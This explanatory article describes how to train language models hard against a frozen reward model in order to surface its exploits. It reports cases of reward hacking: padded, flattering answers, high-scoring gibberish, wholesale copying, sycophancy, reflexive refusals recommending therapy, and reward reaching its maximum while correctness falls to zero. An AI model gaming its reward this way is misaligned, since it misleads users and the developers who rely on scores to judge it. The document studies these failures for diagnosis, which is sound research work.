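# Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model as a way to discover its exploits

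## Reward models, policies and overoptimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Labelers compare answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeler would pick. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method is appealing largely because it saves on human labeling. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected at most 60,000 human choices for a task and then trained on two million scored outputs.

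The reward model's score is only a prediction, so a language model trained hard enough against it ends up producing outputs that score very well but are useless to readers. These outputs, which developers usually try to avoid, also carry information about the reward model's errors. Researchers can produce them on purpose by holding the reward model fixed and optimizing well past the useful point, and then study what still scores highly.

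### How comparisons become a score

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). Labelers compare responses rather than score them. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent absolute ratings, so they asked labelers to pick the best of four options. Most later work uses pairs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started from a language model that could already summarize, added an output layer that returns a single number, and trained the result on pairs of summaries in which a labeler had marked the better one.

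The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose response A scores 1.5 and response B scores 0.3. The formula converts the difference of 1.2 into a 77% probability that a labeler prefers A. The training loss on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the labeler's choice. The loss is 0.26 if the labeler picked A and 1.46 if the labeler picked B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward each other and eventually reverses their order. Scores of 101.5 and 100.3 would give the same probability, since only the difference enters the formula. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

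In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared the probabilities predicted by their reward models (which they call "preference models") with labelers' choices on held-out pairs. The match was very close for models trained only on helpfulness data, but it got worse as the responses got better. Their final reward model agreed with labelers on 74% of pairs from the original models, 70% of pairs where an earlier reward model had already filtered the responses, and 67% of pairs from models that had been through RLHF.

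All of this concerns responses that resemble the training data. Comparisons constrain the reward model's scores only for such responses, and Stiennon and colleagues note that their model was trained on a small number of comparisons, from a fairly narrow range of summaries. The model still scores any other text, but nothing in its training guarantees that those scores mean much.

Bai and colleagues give a good example, in which they compare two responses to a question about how American presidential elections work. One response admits to not knowing and suggests Google, while the other explains the Electoral College at length but gets the numbers of electors wrong. Their reward models strongly favored the wrong explanation. Bai and colleagues suggest that this may be because researchers wrote both responses by hand, while the training pairs came entirely from language models. That seems plausible,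 though a hurried labeler might well have picked the long answer too.

### The policy and the penalty on drift

In reinforcement learning the thing that acts is the policy. Here it is the language model under optimization, viewed as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model from which optimization starts, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. The usual measure of how far the policy has drifted is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

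KL(π, π_ref) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ], with y sampled from π

To estimate the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the reference policy, one samples responses from the optimized policy, calculates how many times likelier each is under that policy than under the reference policy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If training restricts the policy to a set of responses whose total probability under the reference policy was one in a thousand, without changing their relative probabilities, the divergence is log 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

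Developers then look for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where β sets the price of drift. In practice they subtract β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from the score of each sampled response. Both Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues give two main reasons for this penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single response, and it keeps the policy near text on which the reward model's scores are still worth something.

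The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Ziegler and colleagues used to check how well their training was working:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

To prove this, we use Z for the constant that makes the right-hand side sum to one, and π_opt for the resulting distribution. The objective for a given prompt then equals β · log Z − β · KL(π, π_opt). The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π_opt.

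The formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each possible response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. A smaller β makes that growth steeper. For the earlier pair, A and B, with scores of 1.5 and 0.3, a β of 1 makes A about 3.3 times likelier relative to B than it was under the reference policy. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 163,000. A large β therefore keeps the optimum close to the reference policy. As β shrinks toward zero, the reference policy's preference for normal text matters less and less, and the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring responses.

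This is also why rare outputs matter. Suppose the reference policy produces a strange kind of response once in a million samples and, for simplicity, that all other responses share one lower score. The strange kind makes up more than half of the optimal policy's output once its lead in score reaches β · log(1,000,000), or about 13.8 times β. The required lead is nearly 14 points at β = 1, which a reward model may never give, but only about 1.4 points at β = 0.1.

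Real training runs do not reach the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal reward by sampling at low divergences, where this was practical. After two million training outputs, their policy was still significantly below that estimate, though more training largely closed the gap. They set the penalty coefficient β to 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, so a drift of 100 nats would lower the reward by a tenth of a point, and they say the penalty might have been unnecessary.

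### Proxy reward, gold reward and exploits

The proxy reward is the score from the reward model being optimized against. The gold reward is the independent measure of quality that researchers use to check the proxy: human ratings, correct answers where a task has them, or a separate and stronger reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels.

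Overoptimization means continuing to optimize after the gold reward has stopped rising, while the proxy reward still climbs. Gao and colleagues treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture from his course on RLHF. In his account, an overfitted model does worse on held-out data by the same metric it improved on in training, whereas an overoptimized policy may keep improving by its metric even on prompts it has never seen. Holding out more prompts will not expose the problem, because the metric itself no longer matches what people want.

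Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One response reads: "About ten minutes, then cold water." Another reads: "What a wonderful question! Boiling an egg is a truly rewarding process, and the timing is absolutely essential. There are several key factors to consider, and each of them matters. By weighing these factors carefully, you can be fully confident of a perfect egg every time!" The reward model scores the first response at 1.1 and the second at 3.9. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply a 94% probability that a labeler would choose the second, but a labeler would almost certainly choose the first, because the second never gives a time.

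The reward model probably came to score this way because the longer and warmer answers in its training pairs were also the better ones and so won more often, and the network learned to favor length and warmth. A consistent preference for a feature that people do not want in itself is a bias. Biases can be measured directly. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits. When the improvements made a summary shorter, a separate group of people chose the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the larger of the two main reward models chose it only 62.6% of the time.

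An exploit is a recurring kind of output that earns high proxy reward through a bias in the reward model but is poor by the gold measure. A single padded, empty answer about eggs is not an exploit, but the padding becomes one if the optimized policy pads its replies that way on many prompts. A reward model can also have a bias that no policy ever exploits, because the text that triggers it may be too rare under the reference policy or another kind of output may earn more reward.

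### Stopping early and carrying on

In ordinary training, overoptimization is unwanted, and developers limit it by raising β, stopping the run early, or gathering fresh comparisons on the policy's current outputs and retraining the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run. Bai and colleagues retrained theirs about once a week, each time with comparisons collected from their newest policies.

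In a diagnostic run, by contrast, the researcher freezes the reward model's weights while the policy trains, because retraining the reward model would patch a bias just as the policy began to make it visible. The researcher also lets the divergence grow past the point where a sensible developer would stop. The policy is expected to get worse by the gold measure, but the researcher only wants to study its outputs and has no plan to deploy it.

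The reason to do this deliberately is that exploits can get through ordinary checks. Lambert's main example is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made the model endorse nearly anything users told it. OpenAI released the update on April 25, 2025 and withdrew it three days later. The update had done well on offline benchmarks, and users in trial comparisons had preferred it. Expert testers said that something felt off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery. Training much further against the same reward signal might have prompted OpenAI to add one, though that is speculation.

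### Early runs that went too far

Researchers observed overoptimized outputs before anyone had measured the effect carefully. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy to continue passages from novels, and rewarded it using a fixed classifier that had been trained on Amazon reviews to score text for positive sentiment. When they removed the KL penalty, the policy continued unrelated passages with the same string, which included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier's average score was about +8.0, equivalent to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive. When they added a bonus for varied output, the policy still produced gibberish, though it was more varied.

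The failure in their summarization runs was harder to see. The policies became what the paper called "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had predicted the labelers' preferences correctly and the labels themselves were flawed, which is presumably why regular retraining on new labels did not stop the copying. Ratings from the same labelers would then make a poor gold reward. The copying still had some value, since the researchers' own check found that 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries made only claims that the source supported.

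Stiennon and colleagues deliberately overoptimized an early reward model. They trained a series of summarization policies against it, each with a different β, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preference. The researchers published samples from a policy that had drifted about 250 nats and described them as "long, low quality, and full of idiosyncrasies", though still recognizable as summaries of the right post. When they instead optimized for ROUGE, an older automatic metric that counts word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

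Human comparisons at every stage of a run are slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues tried a cheaper check. They split their comparison data in half and trained a "train" reward model on one half and a "test" reward model on the other. They optimized the policy against the train model only, and used the test model to score the same outputs. The two models' scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model's average score rose above the test model's, which suggests that the policy was exploiting quirks of the train model. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

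Bai and colleagues caution that the two models may share failures, which matters when looking for exploits. The same labelers judged the same kinds of response in both halves of the data. If they overvalued length, both reward models would too, and the two scores would rise together. So the lack of a gap between the scores is only weak evidence against overoptimization, though a gap is good evidence of it.

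The same project also produced an exploit that the team traced to how it had collected its data. At an earlier stage, many of the policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues separated the policy's scores by type of prompt. Scores on harmlessness prompts had reached the extreme upper end of the range in the comparison data, while scores on helpfulness prompts were still well within the normal range. For harmlessness, labelers had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the reward model learned what to mark down but almost nothing about what a thoughtful reply to a delicate question looks like. As a result, a flat refusal was enough for a very good score. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

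## How a run against a frozen reward model is set up

A diagnostic run uses the same software as ordinary RLHF training, but the researcher changes a few settings, most of which normally keep the policy close to its starting point, and saves much more of the policy's output.

### The training loop

The researcher starts with a set of prompts, a reference policy and a frozen reward model. Training then repeats the usual RLHF cycle, in which the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm updates the policy. At intervals, the researcher saves a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, to study later.

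Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) describe one such loop in unusual detail in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They reproduced the Reddit summarization experiments of Stiennon and colleagues with models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. Each batch held 512 responses, and training ran for a million responses, or about 1,950 batches. The dataset had 116,722 posts, so the policy summarized each post eight or nine times.

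### PPO and GRPO

Most published runs use one of two learning algorithms. The first, proximal policy optimization (PPO), treats each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action. For each token it estimates an advantage, A, which is how much better the response turned out than expected at that point. A separate value network supplies the expectation. Huang and colleagues initialized their value network as a copy of the reward model, but its weights change during training while the reward model's stay frozen.

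PPO then adjusts the policy to increase the following quantity, summed over tokens:

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here ρ is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the response. With ε at 0.2, a common choice, once a token with a positive advantage is 1.2 times as likely as before, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective. This limits how much the policy changes on one batch, but not its total drift. A token that became 1.2 times as likely on each of 100 batches would end up about 80 million times as likely as at the start, so even very rare outputs can become common in a long run.

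The reward model scores whole responses, so its score is applied only at the last token. *Back to Basics* (2024) explains that every earlier token receives only its share of the KL penalty. If the KL coefficient β is zero, the earlier tokens receive no reward of their own.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value network. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the group's own scores supply the expectation:

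A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Every token in response i gets the same advantage, A_i. Suppose the policy answers the earlier question about boiling eggs four times, and the reward model gives scores of 1.1, 1.5, 1.9 and 3.9. The highest score goes to the padded answer that never gives a time. The mean is 2.1 and the standard deviation is about 1.08, so the advantages are −0.93, −0.56, −0.19 and +1.67. The update makes the padded answer more likely and the other three less likely, including the plain, correct one.

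Because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation, scores of 1.11, 1.15, 1.19 and 1.39 would give exactly the same advantages, although the gaps are only a tenth as large. This matters for finding exploits because a very slight bias, or noise, can push the policy as hard as a strong bias, provided nothing else separates the responses in the group. If all four scores are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

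### Settings that differ from a production run

Production runs usually set β to a small but not negligible value. Huang and colleagues used 0.05. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used the same value but lowered it to 0.0325 for its largest reward models, on the grounds that better reward models are harder to overoptimize. Diagnostic runs set β at or near zero. Gao and colleagues used zero in all their reinforcement learning experiments except those that tested the penalty. In those tests, the penalty had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on other settings.

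Setting the KL coefficient β to zero isn't always the best choice, because the policy may drift quickly into gibberish, as it did when Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy specifically to find exploits in a frozen reward model and kept a KL term to prevent degenerate outputs. For finding exploits that might plausibly turn up in a deployed model, a small positive β may well be more useful than none.

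How small β needs to be depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that multiplying all the scores by a factor has the same effect as dividing β by it. A β of 0.05 on scores that vary by ten points is equivalent to 0.005 on scores that vary by one. Some training software also rescales rewards by default, as *OpenRLHF* (2024) does for stability, so the β in the settings file may not be the effective penalty on drift. The setup also requires switching off any adaptive KL controller. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that early PPO implementations used one to raise or lower the penalty toward a target KL, which would pull the policy back just as it began to drift.

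Removing the penalty also removes a pressure to keep responses short. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) notes that each token adds its own expected penalty, so longer responses lose more reward. For example, if the policy has drifted by 0.1 nats per token and β is 0.05, a response of 100 tokens loses 0.5 points and one of 400 tokens loses 2 points. If responses grow longer at β = 0, the reward model may have given longer responses higher scores all along, with the penalty masking the effect.

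A diagnostic run continues well past the peak in gold reward, so it helps to know how fast the policy will drift. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A policy that has moved 1 nat after 100 steps would be at about 4 nats after 200 and 100 nats after 1,000, with 19 of those nats covered in the last 100 steps. Evenly spaced checkpoints therefore get further apart in KL as the run goes on, and a researcher who wants to know when an exploit first appeared may need to save checkpoints more often late in the run.

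In a diagnostic run, the cap on response length should be well above the reference policy's usual length. Huang and colleagues capped summaries at 53 tokens, the length of the longest human-written summary in their data. That is sensible for making good summaries, but a policy under that cap could never learn to write 300-token ones, even if the reward model scored them higher. Some cap is still necessary because responses would otherwise grow until they exhausted memory or exceeded the reward model's maximum input length.

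Sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the policy favors its most likely tokens, also affects how often rare outputs appear. Huang and colleagues and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* both sampled at 0.7, which makes unlikely tokens rarer than they are in the policy's actual distribution. A temperature of 1 samples from that distribution unchanged.

Several seeds are necessary because chance determines which rare outputs the policy samples early and then reinforces. Huang and colleagues ran four seeds for each model size. At 1 billion parameters, two runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats and produced summaries with the words run together, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". GPT-3.5, which they used as a judge, preferred these policies' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Both runs still achieved a higher total reward, even though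 the KL penalty at 85 nats came to 4.25 points, so the failure wasn't visible in the training objective. Huang and colleagues trained a new reward model for each seed, which may also have contributed to the differences between runs. In a diagnostic run the reward model stays the same, so differences between seeds come only from the policy's training.

Prompts should resemble those of the planned deployment, since an exploit that raises the reward on requests for summaries may not raise it on requests for code. A few prompts from other settings are still useful for testing checkpoints, because learning an exploit on one task can change behavior on others. When Beigi and colleagues trained a policy to exploit a reward model on programming tasks, its rate of sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in the training rewarded sycophancy.

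### What to record at each checkpoint

At every checkpoint the policy should answer the same held-out prompts, so that differences between checkpoints reflect the policy and not the questions.

| Record | How to measure it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Mean and spread of the frozen reward model's scores | Shows whether optimization is still making progress |
| Gold reward | Human ratings, correct answers or a separate reward model | Locates the point where quality begins to fall |
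| KL divergence | Average log ratio, with its standard error | Measures drift from the reference policy |
| Length | Tokens per response, and the share that reach the cap | Reveals length exploits and truncation |
| Diversity | Distinct responses per prompt, and phrases that recur across prompts | Reveals collapse onto a template |
| Raw samples | Full text with prompt, score and reason for stopping | Supplies the material for all later analysis |

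Gold reward is the most expensive of these and the hardest to do without. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small model on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The scores came from a frozen process reward model, which grades each step of the reasoning. They logged the reward alongside the share of correct final answers. In one run the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to zero, so the run would have looked successful if they had logged only the reward.

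Diversity needs its own measure because a policy can have a healthy average score while giving nearly the same response every time. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that standard reinforcement learning objectives tend to favor narrow, repetitive patterns under sustained pressure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, since pressure on one of these can move to another. These measures cover only exploits that someone has already thought of. To find others, the researcher needs the raw text from the run, and storing it costs little compared with repeating the run.

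### Estimating the KL divergence

The KL divergence between two language models can only be estimated, because an exact calculation would require summing over every possible response. The usual estimate is the average log ratio over a sample of the current policy's responses, where each response's log ratio is the sum of its tokens' log ratios. The temperature must be the same for sampling and for calculating the current policy's probabilities, or the average won't estimate the KL divergence between the two models. Huang and colleagues also turn off dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, because it makes a token's probability change from one calculation to the next.

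This estimate is correct on average, but it becomes much noisier as the policy drifts. Suppose that late in a run 99% of responses have a log ratio of about 30 nats, while 1% are 400 tokens of gibberish at 5 nats per token, or 2,000 nats each. The true divergence is about 50 nats. A sample of 64 responses has a 53% chance of containing no gibberish, which gives an estimate of about 30. A sample with one gibberish response gives about 61. The curve may therefore jump between checkpoints even when the policy hardly changes.

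A common alternative adds π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1 to each log ratio. This leaves the average unchanged and ensures that no single estimate is negative. It works well while the two policies are close, but late in a run the current policy may almost never produce some ordinary responses. When it does produce one, the added ratio is enormous. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) shows that some alternative estimators have unbounded variance, and proposes a safer one. At each position in a sampled response, it calculates the exact divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions instead of using only the sampled token. Its variance is never higher than that of the usual estimate, but it cannot help much if the sample contains none of the rare responses that matter. Late in a run, the researcher should use more samples, report the standard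 error, and not read much into differences of a few nats.

### Best-of-n as a cheap substitute

Best-of-n needs no training. The reference policy writes n responses to a prompt, the frozen reward model scores them, and the researcher keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n means more optimization.

Gao and colleagues give an example that uses a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, a proxy reward model of 12 million, and the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts are this erratic, so the trend appears only in an average over many prompts.

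One large pool of samples is enough to calculate the expected gold reward for every smaller n. If the pool's N responses are ranked from lowest to highest proxy score, the i-th has the highest proxy score in a random subset of n with probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The expected gold reward for that n is the sum of the gold scores weighted by these probabilities.

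The KL divergence also has a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy, let u be a response's percentile by proxy score, as a fraction between 0 and 1. For a random response from the reference policy, u is uniformly distributed. For the best of n responses, its density is n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

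For n = 1,000, the formula gives 6.91 − 1.00, or about 5.9 nats. For n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried, it gives 11.00 − 1.00, or about 10.0 nats. Sixty times as many samples add only about four nats. The less extreme of Huang and colleagues' two runs reached 50 nats, and matching that would take more than 10²² samples per prompt.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same formula under an explicit assumption. The derivation above also needs an assumption, that responses almost never tie, which fails for short answers. If the higher-scoring answer to a yes-or-no question has a probability of one half, the best of 1,000 is almost certain to be that answer, and the true divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an upper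 bound that uses the reference policy's probability for the chosen response and handles such cases.

The main limitation of best-of-n is that it can only choose among responses the reference policy writes. It can make a given kind of response at most n times more likely, since the response must appear among the n samples to be selected. A kind that appears once in a million samples has a 0.1% chance of appearing among 1,000, about a 6% chance among 60,000, and an even chance only among nearly 700,000 samples for each prompt. Reinforcement learning can also only reinforce what the policy samples, but each update changes what the policy samples next. A slightly odd phrase becomes common, then a version with two such phrases, and after enough steps the policy routinely writes text that the reference policy would almost never have produced. So best-of-n is a good first check for exploits close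 to normal behavior, but finding none is only weak evidence of what a long training run would find.

### Exploits and setup artefacts

Some strange outputs result from bugs in the training code rather than flaws in the reward model. The code may pass the reward model the wrong text or read its score from the wrong place, and the policy learns to exploit the error.

Truncation is probably the most common cause. In the setup of Huang and colleagues, the reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the end-of-text token, a marker that the policy writes when it has finished. In one summary whose scores they print, most earlier tokens score between about −4 and −7, the last word scores −1.83, the question mark after it 0.24, and the end-of-text token 0.65. If the cap cuts off a response before the end-of-text token, the response's score is undefined, and code that reads the last number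 instead will reward the policy more or less at random.

The standard remedy is to give any unfinished response a fixed low reward, but the value matters. Huang and colleagues used −1, following what they believe the original experiments did. In one of their examples, a reward model gave −3.4 to a summary from the reference policy and −1.7 to the human-written one. An unfinished response would have scored higher than both, so a policy could learn never to finish. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used −10, which makes this less likely. A rising share of responses at the length cap is a warning sign that the policy is learning not to finish.

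Earlier training can also cause a model to omit the end-of-text token. Many developers use the same token to mark the end of a text and to pad short texts to a common length. Training ignores padding, so the model never learns to stop, and Huang and colleagues warn that it will often keep writing. During a diagnostic run, this would look much like a length exploit. Developers can tell the two apart before the first update, because the reference policy already fails to stop if padding is the cause.

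Template bugs are harder to notice. A reward model is trained on prompts and responses in a particular layout, with special markers between them, and its scores may shift if the training code leaves out a marker. Huang and colleagues say that even a stray space after the "TL;DR:" that introduces a summary can produce odd text, because of how models split text into tokens. To catch such bugs, it helps to run held-out comparison pairs through the loop's own scoring code before training. Huang and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with labelers on 69% of such pairs, so a loop that reached only 55% with the same model and pairs would have a bug.

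After the run, the researcher can take each suspicious output, make sure it ends properly, and score it again with the reward model's original code, outside the training loop. If the score stays high and the output is poor by the gold measure, the fault is in the reward model. If the score drops sharply, the policy was exploiting a bug in the training code, and the researcher should fix it and repeat the run.

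## How true quality falls as the proxy score rises

Stiennon and colleagues saw labelers come to dislike summaries that their reward model scored highly, but they compared only a few policies. Gao and colleagues later made the first careful measurement of the effect, and much of the work since then reuses their setup or starts from their formulas.

### The synthetic experiment

To avoid the cost of human ratings, Gao and colleagues replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. A policy wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model always labeled the response it scored higher as the preferred one. The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons this way, held out 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They dropped two even smaller proxies because these did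 little better than chance.

They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the outputs with both the proxy and the gold model. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs. They shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means that the optimized policy's responses score, on average, one standard deviation higher than the starting policy's.

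The gold model is deliberately much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same kind of setup, explains that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. The imitation is imperfect because Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for all their reward models, and they list correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to people.

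### Two formulas

The results are simplest in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. If R is the average gold reward, then for best-of-n

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and each reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β in the training objective, which was zero in most of these runs.

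Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold reward well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. It implies an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small drifts. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. A power law needs an extra constant, and its best fits were close to the logarithmic form anyway.

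The researchers found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It appears to grow roughly in proportion to d at high drift, so it keeps rising while the gold reward peaks and then falls.

The same KL divergence also has different effects under the two methods. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and also more before gold reward starts to fall. Some changes to the policy increase KL divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

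### Locating the peak

For reinforcement learning, the slope of the curve is

dR/dd = α − β log d − β

Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At the peak, the bracket α − β log d* equals β, so the gold reward is R* = βd*. The slope falls steadily as d grows, so this is a maximum.

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration, the gold reward peaks at d* = exp(1), or about 2.72, which is a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats. Its value there is 0.5 × 2.72, or about 1.36. It falls back to zero when log d = α/β = 2, at a KL divergence of about 54.6 nats. By 100 nats it is about −1.5, so the policy is worse than the one training started from.

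The curve's shape relative to its peak doesn't depend on α or β. When d is k times its value at the peak, the formula gives a gold reward of k(1 − log k) times the peak reward. The same steps for best-of-n put the peak at d* = α/(2β) and give a factor of k(2 − k).

| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Share of the peak gold reward, reinforcement learning | Share of the peak gold reward, best-of-n |
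|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 | 0% | −195% |

Without a penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A run twice as long as the ideal one therefore keeps 61% of the improvement, and one about 2.7 times as long loses all of it.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models are harder to overoptimize. For best-of-n, both constants change smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, and only β fell as the reward model grew. The peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, so small changes in β move it a lot. With α still at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the illustrative peak from 7.4 to 20.1 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

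More training data also helps, though the trend is less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. The average loss on held-out data, which would be 0.693 for guessing, was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would withstand optimization equally well regardless of size, but found only weak evidence for it.

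The KL penalty acted much like early stopping in these experiments, because gold reward depended only on the policy's KL distance from its starting point. At a given distance, runs with the penalty earned more proxy reward but no more gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* contradicts this result, stating that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. Both claims may hold in different setups, so a researcher who relies on either should rerun the comparison.

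Their formula also suggests why retraining the reward model helps. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model each time and unchanged constants. Together, the rounds yield βd log k more gold reward than a single run. With the illustrative constants and a total distance of 5, a single run ends at about 0.98, while five rounds end at 5.0. Gao and colleagues expect this to fail once the rounds become too short, and real gains are much smaller. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) retrained small open reward models over four rounds. The improvement leveled off after about three, and some overoptimization remained at the end. Their most reliable method restarted from the original policy each round, so it didn't test the formula directly. Policies that continued from an overoptimized one often never recovered.

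### Why the curve bends down

Gao and colleagues explain the shape with a taxonomy of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise. Choosing high-scoring responses then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, this much gold reward:

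Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise has half the variance of the gold reward, each additional point of proxy reward brings two thirds of a point of gold reward. This explains why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, but it can't explain why gold reward falls, because the fraction is always positive.

Another mechanism must explain the fall, and Gao and colleagues think it is mostly extremal Goodhart. Optimization pushes responses outside the range of the reward model's training data, where the relation between score and quality changes. In the earlier egg example, the reward model learned to favor length from training pairs that didn't show where length stops helping. The policy keeps lengthening its answers well past that point, until they no longer give a time.

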